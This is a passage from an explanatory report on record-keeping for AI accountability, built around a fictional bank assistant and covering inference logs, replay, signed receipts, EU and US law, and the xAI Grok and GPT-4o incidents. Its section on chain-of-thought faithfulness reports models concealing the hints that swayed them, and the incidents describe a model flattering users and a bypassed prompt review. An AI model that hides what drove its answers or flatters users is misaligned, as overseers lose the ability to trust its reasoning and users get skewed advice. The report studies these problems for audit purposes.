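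The developer also has a reason not to register statements, since each one could help a customer prove the developer wrong. A developer with few competitors can refuse to register any. To require registration, AI buyers would need the kind of leverage that browsers have over certificate authorities.

Ojewale and colleagues propose a shared ledger for AI development, in which a neutral operator would combine events from several organizations, but their prototype doesn't include such an operator. Developers already use Sigstore's public log when they sign models, although it records signatures rather than approvals or test reports. One bank probably can't persuade a large AI developer to register more than that, but a group of banks might if they made receipts a condition of purchase.

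## Limits of recording decisions and the reasons given for them

If the group of banks succeeds and suppliers register their approvals and test reports, the banks will have signed records of what people decided about a model, often with a reason attached. Each bank will also have its own records of what the deployed model decided, such as which mortgage BankGPT recommended on 9 April, and perhaps the reasoning the model wrote before it answered. But the reasons recorded for a decision, whether a person's or a model's, may have had little to do with it.

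### Ticked boxes in operating theatres

The committee's second approval of BankGPT cites a test report, but the log doesn't show whether anyone opened the report. Similarly, when reviewers approve a code change without comment, as they often did at the company that He and colleagues studied, the record doesn't show whether they read the change.

Researchers have measured the gap between what people record and what they do more directly in hospitals. Since 2008 the World Health Organization has promoted a checklist that surgical teams go through aloud at three points in an operation. In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 operations in one Copenhagen operating theatre with the items a nurse had ticked in the patients' electronic records.

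| Part of the checklist | Items ticked in the record | Items heard on video |
|---|---|---|
| Before anaesthesia | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first incision | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 89% | 47% |

The records also showed a final check in 93% of operations, but the video showed one in only 80%. Half of the eight-item checks before the first incision took 42 seconds or less.

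Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so the staff may have done some of the uncounted items silently. But the team can't catch a mistake that nobody mentions. The staff also knew about the cameras, which probably made them more careful than usual.

Forms with gaps may be filled in more honestly than complete ones. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* reports that the form was in the patient's chart after 93% of operations, but only 22% were complete. It cites earlier research in which patients' odds of dying were 56% lower when the team had completed the checklist, with no clear benefit from an incomplete one. A complete form therefore seems to carry some information, though teams may also skip items in emergencies, when patients are already in more danger.

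If the bank added a box marked "I have read the test report", committee members would probably tick it out of habit too. A log of who opened the report would be better evidence, because it could prove that the chair hadn't opened it, although it couldn't prove that she had read it.

### Reasons for overriding a warning

A RiskWaiver closely resembles the override prompt in hospital software, which warns staff about dangerous drug combinations and asks for a reason when they override a warning. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined about 4.2 million overridden warnings in two Saudi hospitals. Staff chose no reason for 37.7% of them. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which shows that a doctor agreed but not why. They typed their own explanation for less than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless,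 such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Requiring a reason helps less than one might hope. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert that recommended treatment for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure. To close it, doctors had to accept it, postpone it or give a reason for overriding it. They overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts, and for 650 of those overrides the reason was a promise to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. An auditor can check such a promise only if someone records whether the doctor kept it. Doctors postponed another 182 alerts without having to give a reason.

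Some of the typed comments were useless, such as "x". Others were very informative, such as "angioedema to ACE!", which refers to a dangerous swelling that the recommended type of drug can cause. The poor comments were partly due to timing, because the alert appeared when the doctor opened the chart, sometimes before the doctor had ever met the patient. The alert still did some good overall, since 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw it received treatment in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of the others.

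A decision can be poor even when the reason recorded for it sounds sensible. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides of drug warnings to be inappropriate. The most common reason, given 218 times, was "will monitor as recommended", which sounds responsible whether or not anyone monitors the patient.

These doctors and nurses made many quick decisions a day, so the studies apply better to routine changes than to a major release. One such change was the switch to prompt template T2, for which the only logged reason was "shorter answers".

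### Reasons written afterwards or written for a court

If the committee's secretary adds a reason in June, after the complaint, a trusted timestamp reveals the delay, but it can't reveal that a promptly recorded reason was invented. Suppose the head of digital channels waived the irregular-income test because the launch date was fixed, and then looked for a more respectable explanation. She might write "limited pilot, low exposure" within the hour, and may even believe it.

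People also write more cautiously when they expect a hostile reader. OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times showed how much of a firm's data a court can demand. If the head writes "we haven't tested irregular incomes and the launch can't wait", a future claimant's lawyer will quote her. "Risk assessed as acceptable" is much less useful to the lawyer. Tamper evidence could make this worse, because people are likely to be more guarded in a record they can't change without leaving a trace. The incentive to write defensively is obvious, but its effect is uncertain because the hospital studies don't measure defensive wording.

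The bank can make its waivers more useful by asking for information that someone can check later. It could replace the form's open field for a reason with questions about which documents the approver opened, which tests were missing and who disagreed. It could also ask for a prediction, such as "We expect fewer than 2% of pilot users to have irregular incomes." The bank can test this one in March, and a waiver should lapse if its prediction is wrong.

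For the most important decisions, the bank could copy the Copenhagen study and occasionally compare its log with a recording of the meeting.

### What an inference log must hold

The deployed model makes far more decisions than the committee, and the bank can record much more about each. To reconstruct the answer of 9 April, investigators would need the following:

| Part of the record | What it should contain for BankGPT |
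|---|---|
| Input | The customer's messages, including earlier ones in the conversation |
| Instructions | The text and hash of T2, and any other standing instructions the model received |
| Retrieved documents | The exact passages from the bank's mortgage policies that the software gave the model |
| Model | The hash of the weights, or the exact version label if a supplier hosts the model |
| Sampling settings | The temperature, the seed and the limit on length |
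| Tool calls | Each request, such as a search for current interest rates, and its result |
| Output | What the model wrote and what the customer saw after any safety filter |
| Serving setup | The software version, GPU type, number format and batch size |

The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the sampling settings control how the software picks one. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and the seed determines the random choices. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

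Ojewale and colleagues also want investigators to see any emergency fixes and the rollout controls, which determine the version each customer gets. Most of this belongs in the development log, and the inference log only needs to refer to it.

### Full text or hashes

Suppose a bank's AI assistant handles 10 million requests a day and each record takes 4 kB, enough for roughly 650 words. The log grows by 40 GB a day, or 14.6 TB a year, which fits on one large hard drive. If the bank keeps only a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of each record, it needs 320 MB a day, or about 117 GB a year.

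If the model also writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each request, at about four bytes per token, the full log grows by 440 GB a day. The bank can save some space by storing each template and policy document once and referring to it by its hash.

Hashes take up 125 times less space than 4 kB records, but they can settle only whether a transcript that somebody produces matches the one the bank logged. They can't answer the questions that investigators would start with:

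- Did the assistant ask about the customer's income?
- Did it use an outdated interest rate?
- How many other customers received the same advice?

If the bank has deleted the text and the customer has only a screenshot, the hash proves only that some conversation took place.

For an assistant that gives financial guidance, storing the full text is affordable, so the main argument against it is privacy. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the text, keep it long enough for complaints to arrive, and keep the hashes for longer.

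### Why replay can give a different answer

With a complete record, investigators could give the same model the same input and see whether it repeats the answer. However, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that even at temperature zero, the same prompt can produce different text depending on whether the server handles it alone or in a batch. Many engineers assume that a model at temperature zero will repeat its answer, and the paper notes that test suites and automated judges rely on this assumption.

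The cause is the same rounding that makes honest rebuilds of a quantized model differ. A server processes several customers' requests together to use its GPUs efficiently, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the software adds numbers, which changes the rounding. BankGPT's answer can therefore depend on how many other customers were using the service at the time.

The rounding difference usually doesn't affect which token the model picks, because one token is clearly the most probable. But *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can change the choice when two tokens have similar probabilities. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the model wrote "know". In another run on the same question, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have", and every later token was then based on different text.

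One study ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 setups. The contest has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. For two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation was below 2 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on the contest and stayed below 0.4 points on two other tests, but this format requires more memory and computing. The study's software reduces memory use by storing the weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32.

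According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), almost all hosted models can give different outputs for the same input mainly because the load, and with it the batch size, keeps changing (quoted in Willison, 2025). This corrected the popular explanation that outputs vary because GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order. The lab's engineers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time.

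Their remedy is a set of kernels (the small programs that do a GPU's arithmetic) that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers with the usual software and one answer with the new kernels, which were somewhat slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for serving models. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference but accepts that such kernels give identical outputs.

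A bank that runs its own model can therefore make replay nearly exact, but it has to turn these kernels on before the incident and keep the same software and hardware afterwards.

It has less control over a model that a supplier hosts. The supplier may update the model under the same name, or retire it before the complaint arrives. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) describes earlier work that compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version. Such comparisons could expose an undisclosed change, but they wouldn't restore access to the old model.

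Live tools cause a simpler problem for replays. If BankGPT looked up an interest rate on 9 April, the same request in June would return a different rate. Investigators should supply the logged result instead of repeating the request, and they must do so if the tool sends emails or moves money. But if the model makes a request during the replay that it didn't make in April, the log contains no result to supply.

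### Testing causes without an exact replay

Reproducing the answer exactly would confirm that the record is complete, but it wouldn't show what caused the advice. To find the cause, investigators can change one thing at a time. Suppose they give the customer's questions to mortgage-v1 with each template 1,000 times, and it recommends the unsuitable mortgage 180 times with T2 and 5 times with T1. This would be strong evidence that the template change made the bad advice more likely, even if no run reproduced the April answer word for word.

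Auditors can also feed the logged answer back to the model and look at the probability it assigns to each token. If every token was a likely choice, the record is plausible. If several were almost impossible, the logged model, template or settings may be wrong, or someone may have edited the answer. Small rounding differences matter much less here than when the model regenerates the answer, because each token is checked against the logged text before it, so a changed word can't alter the rest.

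### Stated reasoning as a justification

Many current models write out a chain of thought, which is text that works through a problem before the answer. Investigators who want the reason for a decision need to know whether this text is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how far the written steps correspond to the reasoning that the model actually used. A chain of thought can be plausible enough to convince a reader without being faithful. For example, BankGPT might write that a mortgage suits the customer because of its low monthly payments, when it would have recommended whichever product came first in the retrieved document. Investigators could test for this by changing the order of the products and checking whether the recommendation changes.

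Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the design and applies it to more models:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as the user's own opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata.
3. Keep the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer.
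4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chen and colleagues used six types of hint to test whether models mention what influenced their answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Accounts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so investigators shouldn't take detail as a sign that an account is complete. When training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

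Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. Their rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rates were lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to the user's opinion (53.9%). The second figure matters for a bank because customers often say which mortgage they hope to get.

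These rates depend on how one judges whether a passage mentions the hint. Young found that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so it is risky to conclude from the higher rates that reasoning has become more faithful since 2025. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview that monitorability decreased in GPT-6 Astra, meaning that an overseer is less able to detect the model's behaviour from its reasoning.

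Planted hints are also artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with a different argument. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

### When the log holds only a summary

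The bank may not receive the full reasoning. OpenAI and some other providers have given customers a summary instead, and bank staff can't tell what a summary leaves out. Some providers also encrypt the reasoning so that only they can read it.

Young's results suggest that the loss could be large. A keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognize the hint's influence and leave it out of the answer deliberately. But the answers may simply omit it because they are short and nobody asked what influenced them. Either way, a bank that logs only what the customer sees would miss most of these mentions.

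### How imperfect reasoning can still help

The main reply to these studies came from METR, an organization that tests AI models. It argued in the title of a 2025 blog post that chain-of-thought "may be highly informative despite 'unfaithfulness'" (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026). As Young explains the argument, reasoning can be useful without matching a model's internal computation, as long as the text tends to reveal the behaviour a monitor is looking for.

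The reply is convincing for some purposes. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An investigator looking for harmful influences would have caught most of them in that experiment. Young also cites work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut short or corrupted a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changed. The effect varied a lot by task, so the written reasoning matters more to some answers than to others.

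Investigators should treat stated reasoning as a lead to follow up. If BankGPT's reasoning included "the instructions ask for a short answer, so I'll skip the question about income", they would know to test template T2 first. They couldn't rule T2 out just because the reasoning didn't mention it.

### Signed receipts and conversation records

Several drafts submitted to the IETF would make inference records harder to fake. Like Sharif's lifecycle draft, they are individual proposals, not standards.

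Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a signed receipt for each answer from a model that runs in a TEE. The program that serves the model hashes the request, the response and the model files, adds some details about the run, and signs the result. The draft sorts the claims in a receipt by how far an outsider can check them:

| Type of claim | Examples | How the bank can check it |
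|---|---|---|
| Self-asserted | Model name, time, sequence number | It can't, beyond confirming that the program signed the claim |
| Externally corroborable | Hashes of the model, request and response | Compare them with its own copies or a published hash |
| Attestation-corroborable | Measurements of the loaded software | Compare them with the processor's signed report |

Even the claims that the bank can check are limited. The model hash identifies the files but not the exact calculation, which quantization or other optimizations may change as the model runs. The receipt doesn't cover the GPU. The processor usually produces its report when the machine starts, so the report can link the answer to the approved software but not to a particular time. If nobody submits a receipt, the omission can be detected only by a gap in the sequence numbers.

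The receipt doesn't include sampling settings. Tsyrulnikov considers adding them in a later version but notes that a checker could only reject receipts that list the wrong settings. Repeating the request generally wouldn't confirm that the listed settings were used, because production hardware doesn't reproduce outputs bit for bit.

A receipt covers one request, whereas *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for a whole session with an AI agent. Its five types of entry cover messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and system events such as a change of permissions. The record's creator signs it and can register it with a SCITT service. With a common format, auditors would not have to learn each vendor's own layout. A related IETF draft would keep the conversation with people separate from the agent's internal session, which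 might suit a bank that wants to give a customer her conversation but not the agent's tool calls.

The February version of the conversation format doesn't require some details an investigator would want. Timestamps on individual entries are optional, as are the labels that match a tool call to its result. The format allows extra fields but defines none for sampling settings. It also puts a summary of the session, including its start time and the agent's vendor, in a part of the envelope that the signature doesn't cover. Because someone could change that summary without invalidating the signature, auditors should rely on the signed record itself.

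*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) overstates what such records can show. Merkle-tree proofs can't reveal an event that nobody logged, though the draft says they can show that no records are missing. The draft also says the framework will capture the "why" of each decision, but the details it lists are parameters, constraints and surrounding conditions. These are worth recording because investigators can vary them in a test, but they are not the model's reasons.

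Birkholz, Heldt and Steele are more careful. They write in the August version of their draft that its records might help to detect, for example, an agent whose visible reasoning differs from the reasoning behind its actions. With a signed record, the bank could prove that BankGPT wrote a sentence of reasoning before it recommended the mortgage, but the bank would still need experiments to find out whether that sentence was true.

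### What to log at each level of risk

Few firms need all of this for every chatbot. The level of detail should depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do:

| Use | Records of people's decisions | Records of the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, such as giving branch opening hours | Who made each change, and when | Hashes, and the full text of a small random sample |
| Medium risk, such as explaining types of mortgage | Also the documents each approver opened, the missing tests and an expiry date for every waiver | Full text, model and template versions, retrieved documents, sampling settings and tool results |
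| High risk, such as recommending a mortgage or changing an account | Also dissenting views, a prediction to check later, and occasional comparison with recordings of meetings | Also the serving setup, any available reasoning and signed receipts, with software that allows exact replay |

The bank should base the level on what the assistant can do in practice. The digital channels team presented BankGPT as a tool for explaining products and estimating what customers could afford, but by 9 April it was recommending a mortgage to a customer.

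If the bank can keep only some of the high-risk records, it should prioritize the full input and exact versions over the model's reasoning. Investigators can use the input and versions to test any explanation, including one the model never mentioned, but they would have no way to check the reasoning on its own.

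## What the law requires and what a record proves in court

So far the bank has chosen what to log. The EU's AI Act will limit that choice for "high-risk" systems, which include those meant to assess people's creditworthiness. BankGPT doesn't decide who gets a loan, but it estimates what customers can afford, so a regulator might class it as high-risk. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer is an organization that uses a system. The bank built BankGPT for its own customers, so it is both provider and deployer.

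### Logs of how a system operates

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log has to help people spot risks, monitor the system in use and recognize a "substantial modification". *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines this as a change after release that the provider didn't plan for when it first assessed the system against the Act, and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose.

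The switch to prompt template T2 might qualify if the shorter answers dropped a warning the bank needed in order to comply. But Article 12 doesn't require the bank to record who approved the switch or why. The article prescribes exact log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

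Some interpretations of Article 12 of the EU AI Act would produce better records than its text clearly requires. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guide, *Record-Keeping*, links the article to experiment tracking and data versioning, so that a provider can trace a fault back to the training data. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. But a firm could plausibly meet the article's stated purposes without logging any training runs or committee meetings.

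Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Providers and deployers have to keep only the logs they control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

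Six months from the 9 April conversation would end in early October. The customer complained in June, but bad mortgage advice can take years to show, so a regulator could argue that six months is too short for a mortgage assistant. Banks also have to keep the logs as part of the records they hold under financial services law, which may require them to be kept longer.

### Documents about how a system was developed

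The Act covers development mainly through technical documentation, which the provider must keep for 10 years after release, compared with a minimum of six months for logs. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the steps of development, any pretrained model from another firm and how the provider modified it, the origin of the training data, the reasons for key design choices, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

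The annex also requires test logs and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Engineer A would have to sign the January scores. But the annex doesn't specify a digital signature, so a handwritten one would presumably be enough, and he could write any date next to it.

Article 17 also requires procedures for record-keeping and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff. Investigators would learn from the framework who was supposed to approve prompt changes, but not who approved T2. According to Osborne Clarke's text, a bank can meet these two requirements by following the governance rules in financial services law.

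| Provision | What firms must keep or provide | Mainly about | Signature required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 19 | Providers: automatic logs, for at least six months | Operation | No |
| Article 26 | Deployers: the logs they control, for at least six months | Operation | No |
| Article 11 and Annex IV | Providers: technical documentation, for 10 years | Development | Yes, on test logs and reports |
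| Article 25 | Suppliers: information, technical access and help for the provider | Both | A written agreement, in no set form |
| Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models: documentation of training and testing | Development | No |

None of these provisions requires tamper evidence. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but that doesn't cover an insider like the manager who rewrites the bank's own log.

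### What suppliers must hand over

Article 25 addresses the problem that each firm sees little beyond its own work. The EU strengthened it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. A firm that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating in advance that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

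A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model or component for it. The exemption for free and open-source components doesn't extend to general-purpose models. The Omnibus made breaches of both duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Even so, an agreement with BankGPT's model supplier would cover only that supplier. If a data vendor had misled the supplier, the bank would still have no right to the vendor's records.

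Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to document training and testing for regulators and to give firms that build on their models a separate set of information. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* lists what the documentation for regulators must contain, starting with a general description of the model and its intended tasks. Open-source developers are exempt from both requirements unless their model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

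### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. BankGPT went live in February 2026, so the bank could run it for years without meeting the logging rules. If someone later claims that the design has changed, the bank will need a record of the old design, which the Act doesn't require an exempt provider to keep.

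The standards were still unfinished in mid-2026. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists it at the same stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives 14 June 2027 as the European version's publication date, which would leave firms less than six months before the first deadline.

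A second draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a European logging standard written for the Act. It was out for comment in May 2026 and carries a warning not to treat it as a European Standard yet. A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but only after the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

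The draft has a clause on log protection, so the finished standard could require some tamper evidence. The clause shares one page with the rules on storage and retention, which leaves little room to specify hash chains or witnesses. But the draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, which may contain more on log protection.

### American state laws

US states have focused on what developers must publish and report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

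The record-keeping duty in SB 53 is narrow. A developer that removes trade secrets or other sensitive details from a published document must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If the developer also had to publish a hash of the full version, a court could check years later whether anyone had edited that version.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was much stricter about test records. It would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The governor signed the bill that December in return for amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which has no such requirement.

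Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor who visits once a year depends heavily on the records the developer kept between visits. Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, with a way for the public to report misconduct. SB 813, as introduced, would have let approved private bodies certify developers and given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. This defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, and perhaps to look for a lenient certifier.

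### What signatures, timestamps and hashes prove

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, a court can't reject an electronic signature just because it is electronic. But only a "qualified" signature, made with an approved device and a certificate from a supervised provider, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, and the signer can still dispute it, as with a handwritten signature. With a qualified timestamp, by contrast, the court presumes that the date is accurate and the data are unchanged unless someone proves otherwise.

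Sigstore signatures and ordinary timestamps are still admissible, but the party relying on them has to prove what the court would presume for a qualified timestamp. A 2024 amendment extended eIDAS to electronic ledgers. If a qualified provider runs the ledger, the court presumes that the records are intact and in the right order. An AI developer could keep its audit trail in such a ledger, though the AI Act doesn't require it to.

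US federal courts use Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lists items that a party can introduce without calling a witness to show they are genuine. Two additions from 2017 matter here:

- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, if a qualified person certifies that the process produces accurate results.
- Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies the copy by a method such as comparing hashes.

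Certification under the second rule shows that a copy matches the file it was made from, but not that the file was unaltered before it was copied. If the bank's manager rewrites the log in June and an expert copies it in July, the hashes of the copy and the file will match, and the expert can honestly certify the copy. To show that the July file is the same as the March one, the bank needs a hash that was sent outside the bank in March, such as a state of the log that witnesses countersigned.

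### Authentic, true and decisive

According to the committee notes to Rule 902(13), a certificate establishes only that a record is authentic, and the other side can still object on other grounds, such as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Vermont's law on blockchain records similarly presumes that a properly registered record is authentic, but not that its contents are true.

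A US court would treat BankGPT's log differently depending on who offers it as evidence. The customer can use the bank's entries against it, because a party's own statements don't count as hearsay when its opponent offers them. If the bank offers the log to prove that its committee approved the rollout, it will probably rely on the hearsay exception for business records. The entry must come from someone with knowledge of the approval, be made at or near the time, and be a kind of record the bank regularly makes. A judge can still exclude the entry if the circumstances suggest it is unreliable. Trusted timestamps would help the bank show that it made its entries promptly.

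Even an accurate log entry may not settle liability. The log can show that T2 went live without approval, but the customer would typically still have to show that the bank owed her a duty, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused her loss.

The EU has eased this burden for some victims. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software released after 9 December 2026. If a court orders a firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds and the firm fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption can apply if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, which according to the directive's recitals includes lacking a logging function required by law. A patient injured because of NoteAssist could benefit, but BankGPT's customer couldn't, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses.

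### Do mandatory logs make firms more careful?

Supporters of mandatory logs expect people to take more care when a record could expose them. In one of the best experiments on this, *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) gave schoolteachers in rural India cameras with tamper-proof dates and times. A pupil photographed the teacher at the start and end of each day, and the teachers' pay depended on the photographs. Teacher absence was 21 percentage points lower than in comparison schools.

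The researchers attribute the improvement largely to the pay. A record with weaker consequences may change little. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 police officers in Washington, DC, and found no detectable effect on the use of force or complaints.

Critics worry that firms will record less if a court can use the record against them. *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (Miller and Tucker, 2014) found that hospitals were about a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records after their state made such records easier to use in court. Google, a large AI developer, deleted many internal chats after 24 hours by default and trained staff to avoid certain words. In his 2024 ruling that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, Judge Amit Mehta was taken aback by "the lengths to which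 Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", but he did not sanction it.

US procedure encourages this to some extent. Courts can punish a party for losing electronic information that it should have kept for a lawsuit, but that rule doesn't cover information that nobody wrote down.

Both sides could be right about different parts of the record. The hospitals were free to avoid electronic records, but a firm under a legal mandate can't avoid automatic logs. It can still make sure its staff write nothing revealing in a waiver. Lawmakers could therefore require automatic event logs and fixed fields, such as a list of missing tests, penalize gaps in them, and give some legal protection to candid analysis after an incident.

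American hospitals already have a similar arrangement under a 2005 federal law, which largely protects the analysis they prepare for patient safety organizations from use in lawsuits but does not protect the original medical records. A comparable rule for BankGPT would protect the bank's review of what went wrong but still let the customer's lawyer obtain all ten log entries.

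## What records settled in five incidents

Because BankGPT is fictional, its ten log entries contain most of what its investigators need. Real companies keep messier records. Five incidents between December 2024 and September 2026 show how much these records helped people find out what had happened, and why they often didn't prevent it.

### A prompt change at xAI

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed a change to Grok's standing instructions, which it said was made at about 3:15 that morning, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout ‘White Genocide’*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that somebody had bypassed its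 review process for prompt changes.

Engineer B's unapproved switch to T2 was much the same kind of event. Because xAI could give such an exact time, it presumably has a log of prompt changes, which would normally name an account. But *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that the company disclosed neither who made the change nor how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether one employee acted alone or followed an instruction from someone senior, and they have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in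 February.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. It promised that the public could review every change, according to the statement in IT-Online, and that staff would no longer be able to change a prompt without review. Publication does help. Outsiders can compare versions, and anyone who keeps a copy can detect a later rewrite, much as a witness would. When Grok gave racist answers later that year and xAI reversed some prompt changes, there was a published text to examine.

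But the published file shows only what xAI says Grok is running. Someone who bypassed the review again could change the live prompt without changing the public copy. To rule that out, the live service would have to load its prompt from the public repository, and outsiders would need some proof that it did. DiResta, in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, also worried that publication might be "transparency theater that ends quickly if it embarrasses Elon". She wanted companies to keep audit trails for outputs and to disclose when they manually adjust a model because of an executive's decision.

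### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

Nobody bypassed OpenAI's review process when the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and tried the update on a limited number of users, with good results both times. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off". According to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*, the company concluded that it had given their concerns too little weight. The testers may also have been unaware that they should look for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that their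 instructions covered tone and style but didn't explicitly mention it.

OpenAI used the records to explain within a week how the update had passed, but they were less conclusive about the cause of the flattery. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on user feedback, and OpenAI could say only that this signal had probably made the flattery worse. To confirm this, it would have to test the changes separately, as BankGPT's investigators would with their two templates.

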